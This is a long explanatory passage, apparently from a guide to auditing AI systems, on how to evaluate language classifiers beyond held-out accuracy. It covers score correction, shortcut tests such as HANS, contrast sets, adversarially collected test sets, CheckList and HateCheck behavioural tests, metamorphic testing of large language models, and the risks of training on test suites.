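corrected score = A(1 − a) + (1 − A)b

Suppose a system scores 80% on 1,000 items. The judges review 150 of the 800 answers scored right and reject 18 (12%). They also review 100 of the 200 scored wrong and accept 25 (25%). The corrected score is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 75.4%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points from the audit samples. Reviewing only the answers scored wrong would have raised the score to 85%, and reviewing only those scored right would have lowered it to 70.4%.

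For items on which the judges disagree, the auditor can also report the average share of judges who accept the system's answer. A majority-vote score of 75% might mean that nearly all the judges accepted three-quarters of the answers, or that many answers were accepted by only a narrow majority.

A program like the one Northcutt and colleagues used can find more label errors for the same amount of reading, which helps when repairing the test set. But the share of errors among the items it flags is not the error rate of the whole benchmark.

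## Building test items on which a shortcut fails

Suppose a system relies on a shortcut that works for 80% of a benchmark's items. If it is 97% accurate on those items and 55% accurate on the rest, its held-out accuracy is 0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 55%, or 88.6%. A system with no shortcut could get the same score by being 88.6% accurate on both kinds of item. If the shortcut fails on half of the real inputs, the first system's accuracy drops to 76%, while the second's stays at 88.6%.

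More held-out items would not distinguish the two systems, because new items from the same source have the same 80:20 mix. An auditor has to find or write items on which the shortcut fails and score them separately. Such items can be very rare in the original data. In MultiNLI, for example, one shortcut is to answer that the hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that this shortcut fails on only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about seven such pairs, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

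### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set in which such pairs are common. It targets three rules that a model might use to decide that a hypothesis follows from a premise.

| Rule: the hypothesis follows if | Example that breaks the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
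| its words form an unbroken run in the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The researchers wrote ten sentence patterns for each rule, five where it works and five where it fails, and had a program fill each pattern with 1,000 combinations of words. They chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise.

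BERT was 84% accurate on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it nearly always answered that the hypothesis follows. Three other models did the same and scored between 1% and 11% where the rules fail. Random guessing would score 50% there, so scores this low mean the models consistently gave the answers the rules predict. BERT averaged about 55% over all of HANS, which looks like guessing. The pattern appears only when the auditor separates the items where a rule works from those where it fails.

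Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers, however, did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the models' shortcuts.

The failure seems to come mostly from the training data. Other researchers had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap them, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. Its held-out accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score was almost the same whether or not the model followed the three rules on HANS.

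Some of this improvement came from learning the specific patterns in the added data. In another experiment, the researchers left certain patterns out of that data and tested BERT on them. It scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects, but 0% on passives where the hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors". Before the extra training, it had got all of these passives right. The added data still contained passives where the hypothesis does not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "no" whenever the premise was passive. The researchers also tested the full set of added data on comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On the pairs that break the overlap rule, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

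### The same held-out score from different rules

A model's behaviour on HANS also depends on chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports training BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which picks the label. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93% of those pairs.

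The same models scored from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap the subject and object. When several rules fit the training data equally well, small chance differences in training can determine which one a model learns, and a test set from the same source cannot show which rule the model learned. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

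The original HANS paper trained BERT once, so its figures were one draw from this range. Its 16% on lexical overlap was below the later average of 28%, and its 0% on swapped subjects and objects was below the later average of 19%. Results for the other two rules varied less. On items where those rules fail, none of the 100 models scored above 14% for subsequences or 24% for constituents.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful models used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The paper also cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate regions of parameter space, each surrounded by settings that fit the training data less well. This suggests that the two groups learned different methods, rather than the same method to different degrees.

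A retrained product may therefore get the same benchmark score as the old version but fail on different inputs, so a buyer should rerun shortcut tests on each new version. The experiment used a small model trained on one dataset, so it can't show how much today's large models vary between training runs.

### Editing items until the answer changes

HANS uses artificial sentences about doctors, actors and tourists. A contrast set starts from a real test item and adds slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such sets for ten datasets. They recommend four steps:

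1. List the abilities that the dataset should test, such as the order of events or the reach of a negation.
2. Draw items from the existing test set.
3. Have someone who knows the task well change each item just enough to change the right answer, leaving the rest of the wording alone.
4. Label the new items, and have other people answer some of them as a check.

Changing only a few words of a test item leaves in place the clues that a shortcut relies on. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" usually indicates a contradiction. If an editor changes the premise from dogs running to dogs dozing, a model may still wrongly reject "The dogs are sleeping". For most datasets, each edited item took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Items for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each. The editors did not check whether a model got each item wrong as they wrote, because that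 would have biased the set towards that model's weaknesses.

Gardner and colleagues report accuracy on the edited items and consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Consistency falls quickly as sets grow. A model that is 90% accurate on each item, with independent errors, gets all four items of a set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A low consistency score may therefore reflect only ordinary mistakes.

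In five of the ten datasets, each set had one original and one edited item. If errors on the two items were independent, the expected consistency would be the product of the two accuracies.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency expected from independent errors | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
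| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| MC-TACO (how often or how long things happen) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| UD English (which word a phrase belongs to) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

For IMDb, PERSPECTRUM, ROPES and MC-TACO, consistency is close to the expected figure, so it adds little to the two accuracies. The evidence of a problem on these datasets is the drop in accuracy from original to edited items. On UD English, consistency is much lower than expected, and with 150 pairs the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". If the ending is changed to "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". A program that always links "with" to the same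 word gets exactly one of the two right. Gardner and colleagues conclude that their program mostly did this, although the same type of program had scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis.

On BoolQ, by contrast, the model's errors must have been concentrated in relatively few sets. The sets had nearly six items on average, and if they had all been the same size, independent errors would have given a consistency of about 17%, but the actual figure was 59%. Consistency scores from different datasets are comparable only if the sets are of similar size.

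The edited items might have been harder. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, with different people writing and answering. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, much less than the models' accuracy did. On Quoref, which tests who or what a phrase refers to, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's drop there.

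A model that passes a contrast set may still use a shortcut that nobody thought to test. And a model that fails one will not necessarily fail often in use, because the editors decided how many items break the shortcut. If a is the accuracy on real inputs that fit the shortcut, b the accuracy on real inputs that break it, and t the share of real inputs that break it, then

expected accuracy = (1 − t)a + tb

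Suppose a company finds that its model is 97% accurate on 200 real emails where the shortcut works and 55% accurate on 200 where it fails. If the shortcut fails on 40% of a separate random sample of 400 emails, the model's expected accuracy is 80.2%, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Scoring the model's replies to 400 random emails would give almost the same margin with less work, but measuring the two accuracies separately lets the company update its forecast when the mix of emails changes. If the shortcut failed on 60% of emails, for example, expected accuracy would fall to 71.8%.

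Edits that leave the right answer unchanged can also expose a shortcut. The model in the earlier email example answered whichever request came first. If the company swapped the order of the requests in emails that had two, that model would tend to get one version of each email right and the other wrong.

### Items written to fool a current model

To write HANS or a contrast set, someone has to guess where models go wrong. In adversarial collection, people instead write items while a model answers them, and the test set consists of the items it gets wrong. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website for this. A writer enters an item and immediately sees the model's answer. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is right. Researchers then train a new model on the collected items, and the writers try to find items that the new model gets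 wrong.

Kiela and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks stop being challenging too soon and contain clues that make them too easy. GLUE, which its makers had considered too hard for the methods of the time, remained challenging for about a year. They also think that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in critical systems. Their main example is ANLI, a set of sentence pairs collected in three rounds, mostly from Wikipedia passages. Models that scored over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

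On the site's first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the collected items were verified model errors. People were trying to cause these errors, so this rate can't be used to predict how often ordinary users would see one. Changes in this rate from round to round are more informative. In the later rounds of ANLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten.

The Dynabench team acknowledges that its method may produce unnatural text and items that depend too much on one model. It suggests having writers edit real sentences, putting several different models in the loop, keeping items from earlier rounds and testing on ordinary data as well. The items also cost more, at about $1 each for ANLI versus $0.50 for SNLI's validated items, but a test that stays difficult for longer may be worth the price.

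Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks were broken but reject this remedy. They set four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Validity:** a higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task, which requires items that cover the full range of language involved and contain few artifacts.
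- **Reliable labels:** the answers are correct, and the scoring allows for items on which careful people disagree.
- **Statistical power:** the test has enough items, or hard enough ones, to detect differences that matter.
- **Social bias:** the benchmark reveals harmful biases and does not reward them.

Adversarial collection makes a test harder, which helps its statistical power, but it can make the test less valid by removing whatever the target model already does well. As systems improve, detecting further gains does require more test items. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more items to detect. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at two orders of magnitude, although the standard-error formula gives a factor of about 12.

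They also warn that a new model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making different mistakes from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer. For example, suppose the target, model A, gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and those 100 become the adversarial test.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Errors it shares with A | Score on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
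| B | 90% | 60 | 40% |
| C | 80% | 20 | 80% |

Model C makes twice as many mistakes as the others but comes first. The score measures how little a model's errors overlap with A's.

In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concludes that such tests measure neither the relative nor the absolute performance of models. On absolute performance, he argues that even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority on debatable items, and would score zero on a test made only of the items where they disagreed. He would rather have researchers decide what a test should cover, hire careful writers to produce a representative sample, and check every item thoroughly, even if the resulting test is smaller.

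The two sides agree on some uses of adversarial collection. Bowman considers it promising for producing training data, studying how models fail and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Bowman and Dahl would also welcome contests that measure how hard each of several systems is to fool. A buyer can run a small contest by having the same employees spend the same amount of time trying to fool each shortlisted model. This avoids the problem in the table because every model faces items aimed at its own weaknesses.

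### What the experiments found

Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested the ranking argument with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used a filter called AFLite instead of human writers. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four existing datasets with each of the 18 models in turn and tested all 18 on the remaining items.

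Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered every model's score. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the test was filtered with its own base model.

Some of the change in the models' ranking was probably noise. On the filtered MultiNLI and SNLI items, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their order. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which annotators had disagreed. Nie and colleagues showed, by relabelling items from SNLI and MultiNLI, that a single reference label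 is a poor fit for such items.

The evidence on items written by people is thinner. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at about chance and the largest did better. RoBERTa-large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues had only two such target models to examine and drew no firm conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target model's score to judge how difficult an adversarial test is.

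*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from. Crowdworkers were assigned at random to write ordinary questions about the opening passages of Wikipedia articles or to write questions that would fool one of two models, earning a 15-cent bonus for each success. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for BERT, which one group tried to fool, and for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same questions but was not a target.

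| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from the original dataset | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| New questions by writers with no model to fool | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Random questions by writers trying to fool BERT | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Only the questions that fooled BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Questions meant to fool BERT lowered its score by only about three points, a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping only the questions that did fool it lowered its score to zero. The two models were equally accurate on the original questions, but RoBERTa scored 7.3% on those that had fooled BERT, which put it seven points ahead, as we would expect from Bowman's argument. RoBERTa's score fell that low because it shared most of BERT's errors.

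Both models' scores fell most, by about 41 points, when new questions by ordinary writers replaced the original ones. That figure overstates the effect of changing writers, because all the new questions concern passages on which someone had fooled BERT at least once. Still, an auditor who saw only the adversarial score would not have known that the models also did badly on questions nobody had designed to be difficult.

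The study mainly tested whether adversarial questions make good training data. RoBERTa models trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 49.2% of such questions right, compared with 42.9% for models trained on ordinary new questions. On the original held-out questions, the adversarially trained models did worse, with 41.4% right compared with 51.0%. Adversarial training also usually lowered accuracy on 12 other question-answering datasets. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on an adversarial test while making it worse on other questions.

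### Old failures and new models

Tests built to make models fail can also lead people to underestimate them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) traces what happened to a well-known result from 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | With a distracting sentence | Gap |
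|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 20 |

In two years, scores rose by 8 points on the original test and 30 points on the altered one, so the standard benchmark greatly understated the progress. Yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. BERT had scored slightly below chance on one commonsense reasoning test, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

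Bowman thinks exaggerating the weaknesses of language systems backfires. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who called it useless, even when they warn of a real harm such as bias. Anyone who reports a failure should therefore state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

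The results for HANS, contrast sets and ANLI come from older models. They show that a model can have high held-out accuracy while relying on a shortcut, but not which shortcuts current models use. Newer models lost less on Kim and colleagues' rewritten coding tasks, an average of 6.4 points, but the rewriting removed information instead of targeting a shortcut, so these losses are not directly comparable with the older ones.

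A buyer can run HANS on a current model instead of guessing from BERT's score. But HANS has been public since 2019, so the model may have trained on it. The buyer would get better evidence by editing its own inputs to make new test items.

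## Testing one behaviour at a time

A behavioural test starts from one ability, such as handling negation, rather than from existing benchmark items as a contrast set does. It consists of many simple inputs that check only that ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for writing such tests. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers often judge a program by its outputs without reading its code. A buyer can therefore use CheckList on a commercial service whose design and training data are secret.

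### From a list of abilities to a failure rate

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the abilities that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency.
2. For each ability, consider three types of test: minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation.
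3. Generate many cases for each test, from templates or by editing real inputs.
4. Report the failure rate of each test separately.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

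Invariance tests need no labels, so an auditor can run them on thousands of real inputs. If two versions of an input get different answers, at least one answer is wrong. A failure rate of 20% therefore implies an error rate of at least 10% across the two versions. A low failure rate proves much less, because a system that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Suppose a tester fills the first slot with "didn't" or "can't say I", the second with "love" or "like", and the third with "food", "flight" or "service". A program combines them into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", all of which should count as negative. If a system labels nine of them positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75%. Google's sentiment service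 failed 76.4% of the time on the researchers' longer version. To lengthen the lists, a tester can blank out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", use a language model to generate candidates such as "enjoyed" and "regret", and then sort them.

Longer word lists add less evidence than the number of sentences suggests, because sentences from the same template tend to pass or fail together. With 1,000 sentences from five templates and a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the correction for clustered questions gives an effective sample of about 10. Adding a template is therefore usually more informative than adding a hundred nouns.

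### What the tests found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. BERT's held-out accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7% and RoBERTa's was 94.8%. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
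|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain positive or negative words: "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral statements: "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Changed place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Changed opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
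| Negated negative: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Words between the negation and a positive word | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa's worst results, on the two neutral tests, come largely from the setup. SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, so neither model had learned to answer "neutral". The researchers counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that a BERT model trained on SST-2 was 97% confident on average on these tests, so its probabilities seldom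 fell in that range.

The other negation tests don't require a neutral answer. "The food is not poor" passes if the system calls it positive or neutral, and the sentences with intervening words should be labelled negative. RoBERTa mostly did well on these tests, but BERT failed 84.8% of the time when the negation came last. The commercial services offer a neutral label, so the probability band does not explain their failures.

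High confidence also makes some directional tests almost impossible to fail. Adding "I used to think" to a sentence should not make a system more confident, but a system that is already nearly certain can hardly become more confident anyway. Luz de Araujo and Roth add that confidence is a poor measure of sentiment strength, since low confidence can also result from an ambiguous sentence.

Ribeiro and colleagues then checked the SST-2 validation items that contained a negation, 18% of the total. BERT was 91.5% accurate on these and RoBERTa 93.9%, so even a separate score for negation would not have revealed the problem. A system that ignores "not" can often still classify a real review correctly from its other words, but the templates remove most of those clues.

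### Pairing tests with opposite answers

A model that uses a shortcut can pass a single test and appear to have the ability being tested. On Quora's question pairs, BERT and RoBERTa had held-out accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. RoBERTa made no errors on pairs such as "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which are not duplicates. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs such as "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?", which are duplicates. One would expect this pattern from a model that answers "not duplicate" whenever only one question contains "not".

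The two models also failed different tests despite their nearly equal accuracy. When one question asked about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other about life afterwards, BERT always labelled them duplicates and RoBERTa never did.

Tests can have wrong labels too. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the published files wrongly marked pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. An auditor should read some of the cases before reporting a failure rate close to 100%.

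### Do people find more bugs with CheckList?

In the first of two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own tests for negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. These covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect negation such as "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, the paper gives no count of the bugs, and its first author worked at Microsoft.

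The second study was a controlled comparison. Eighteen people with experience of language software had two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on Quora's question pairs. Six had no guidance, six had a list of abilities to test, and six had the list and the template tools. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
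|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of their own bugs on a five-point scale, and the last row counts those rated 3 or higher. A new user who had written no tests rated the bugs again and reached almost the same totals. Most of the gain came from the list, which added 3.3 bugs. The templates added another 0.7, which could easily be chance with six people per group. A buyer with no programmer can therefore get much of the benefit from the list and a few dozen handwritten sentences. The study does not show whether fixing the bugs would have made the system better for its users.

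### Weighting failures by frequency and harm

A failure rate of 100% on a kind of sentence that nobody sends costs nothing. To compare failures, an auditor needs to know how often each behaviour matters in the target distribution and what an error costs:

expected cost per input = Σ wₖeₖcₖ

Here wₖ is the share of real inputs that require behaviour k, eₖ is the error rate on those inputs, and cₖ is the loss caused by one error. Suppose an airline uses a classifier to sort 10,000 messages a week and measures loss in minutes of staff time.

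| Behaviour | Share of messages | Error rate | Errors per week | Minutes per error | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation at the end of a sentence | 0.2% | 90% | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Change of opinion | 1% | 40% | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Typos | 15% | 6% | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Safety hazard described in calm language | 0.5% | 30% | 15 | 120 | 1,800 |

The behaviour with the highest error rate costs the least, and the one with the fewest errors accounts for 71% of the total cost. A message that fits two rows should count in only one of them.

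The error rates in this calculation should come from real messages, because template failure rates can be far too high. BERT failed 74% of the template sentences with words between the negation and the positive word. If it had failed that often on the 18% of SST-2 sentences with a negation, those sentences alone would have lowered its accuracy by 13 points, but it lost only 7.3 points on the whole dataset. Templates are good for finding a weakness, but the airline should then collect perhaps 100 real messages that test for it and score the system on them.

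The shares are also uncertain for rare behaviours. If two messages in a random sample of 1,000 end with a negation, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Some failures are unacceptable however rare they are. The user study's top severity grade meant that no model with such a bug should be in production. These failures need their own limit, since a weighted average could hide them.

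### HateCheck

CheckList leaves the choice of tests to the user. In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a ready-made suite for one task, detecting hate speech. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The suite has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, 18 covering kinds of hate and 11 covering harmless text that resembles it (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022, *Checking HateCheck*). "No [group] deserves to die", for instance, contains a group's name and a threatening word but is not hateful.

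The harmless tests show whether a detector reacts to individual words. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three language models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech.

| Test | Right answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that quotes hate speech to oppose it | Not hateful | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| Reply that refers to hate speech to oppose it | Not hateful | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
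| Abuse of an individual, not of a protected group | Not hateful | 62.1% | 33.6% | 44.4% |
| Hate with extra spaces between letters | Hateful | 7.8% | 33.0% | 24.8% |

A moderation system based on Llama 3 would have caught most of the disguised hate but also removed most of the replies opposing hate. Llama 3 is well behind current models, but a buyer can run the same tests on any detector.

Good results on such tests don't mean that a detector will work on a real platform. The detectors in the HateDay audit, for example, did well on short behavioural tests but badly on a random sample of tweets.

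Later papers extend HateCheck to more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten and drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) used language models and human translators to adapt 655 templates into each of Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Three native speakers checked each of the 16,415 generated cases. About one in six failed, leaving 13,579 for which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no problem with the wording.

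Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 new cases with more local slang. People checked only 100 per language. If one in six cases is faulty, checking 100 is enough to estimate the faulty share to within about 7 percentage points, but nearly all the faulty cases stay in the suite. An auditor using such a suite should read the failed cases before attributing the failures to the detector.

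### Training on the tests

A developer who learns that a system fails a test of negation may add sentences like those in the test to its training data. The system will then probably pass the test, but it may have learned only the test's sentence patterns. In 2022, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on parts of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. BERT improved on the individual tests they had left out, and improved even more on the identity groups they had left out. When they left out a whole class of tests, such as both tests on negation, it did not improve on that class.

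After the extra training, performance on the original tweet datasets fell. For one tweet that asked for a scholarship and had spaces between letters, the probability the model gave the correct label, "not hateful", dropped from 98.5% to 1.4%. HateCheck includes hateful text disguised with extra spaces, so the model may have learned to treat the spacing itself as hateful.

In a 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth applied the same approach to the CheckList suites. The table shows the results for sentiment. They report scores that combine the pass rate with held-out accuracy, and the pass rates in the table are calculated from those scores.

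| | No training on tests | Further training on tests only | Further training on tests and film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy on film reviews | 91.7% | 82.3% | 90.8% |
| Pass rate, new cases of tests used in training | 61% | 100% | 97% |
| Pass rate, tests left out one at a time | 61% | 91% | 89% |
| Pass rate, whole abilities left out | 61% | 80% | 72% |
| Pass rate, whole test types left out | 61% | 55% | 60% |

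A vendor that trained its model on the tests could truthfully report a 100% pass rate. But the same model would pass only 80% of tests on an ability missing from its training, and its accuracy on film reviews had fallen by 9 points. Mixing film reviews into the extra training prevented most of that fall.

Gains on unfamiliar abilities were smaller for identifying duplicate questions, and no method produced a significant gain for reading comprehension. When the researchers trained the reading model on the tests alone, its exact-match score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which is an easy way to pass an invariance test. Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on behavioural tests with current methods. A buyer should ask whether a vendor has done so, and should leave some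 abilities out of any tests it shares with the vendor.

### Automatic tests for large language models

CheckList's invariance and directional tests came from metamorphic testing, a software engineering practice that uses rules for how an output should change, if at all, when the input changes. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 such rules from 44 papers and automated 36 of them. A program or a language model edits each input, the system under test answers both versions, and another program compares the answers.

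*LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool, reports average failure rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2 over about 560,000 tests on four tasks. But when the researchers read a sample of more than 900 failures, only 62% were real. Sometimes the edit had changed the meaning, and sometimes the comparison program had treated two acceptable answers as different. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and task, so an auditor has to check a sample for each rule. One overall correction would be badly wrong for many of them.

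The tests also missed most wrong answers. Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets, so they could check the answer to each original input. That answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but only 10% of all tests both had a wrong original answer and failed. The tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers because a system that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the test failed, which often points to an error on the edited version that the labels alone could not reveal.

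Hand-written edits can have the same problem as automatic ones. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) applied CheckList-style edits to 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. Given background information but no worked examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 94% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o passed only 84% of the negation tests and Gemini only 64%. With 50 questions, the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

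The edits themselves may have caused some of those failures. One negation edit changes "common" to "not uncommon", which leaves the right answer the same, although under the stated rule the answer should generally reverse. A fairness edit changes another question to whether every "female Chief Justice" of the United States could fit on a Boeing 737, which is a different question because no woman had held the office. Gemini also changed its answer about military admissions when "sclerosis" was misspelled, which is better evidence of a fault in the model. Both models are several generations old, so a buyer needs to run such tests on current ones.

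*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) advises companies to start with five to ten rules specific to their own system, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and track the failure rate over time. The trend is useful despite false alarms as long as their rate stays roughly constant. A new model could raise that rate just by phrasing its answers differently, so someone should read a fresh sample of failures after each change of model.

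## Checking whether the test was really unseen

A held-out score is valid only if the system has not seen the test items. Developers usually remove exact copies of these items from the training data, but a system can still score higher because it trained on a reworded question, another sentence from the same document, or a web page that discusses the answer. If a system was trained on a single dataset, an auditor can compare the training and test sets directly. But developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so an auditor has to look for signs of exposure in the model's answers.

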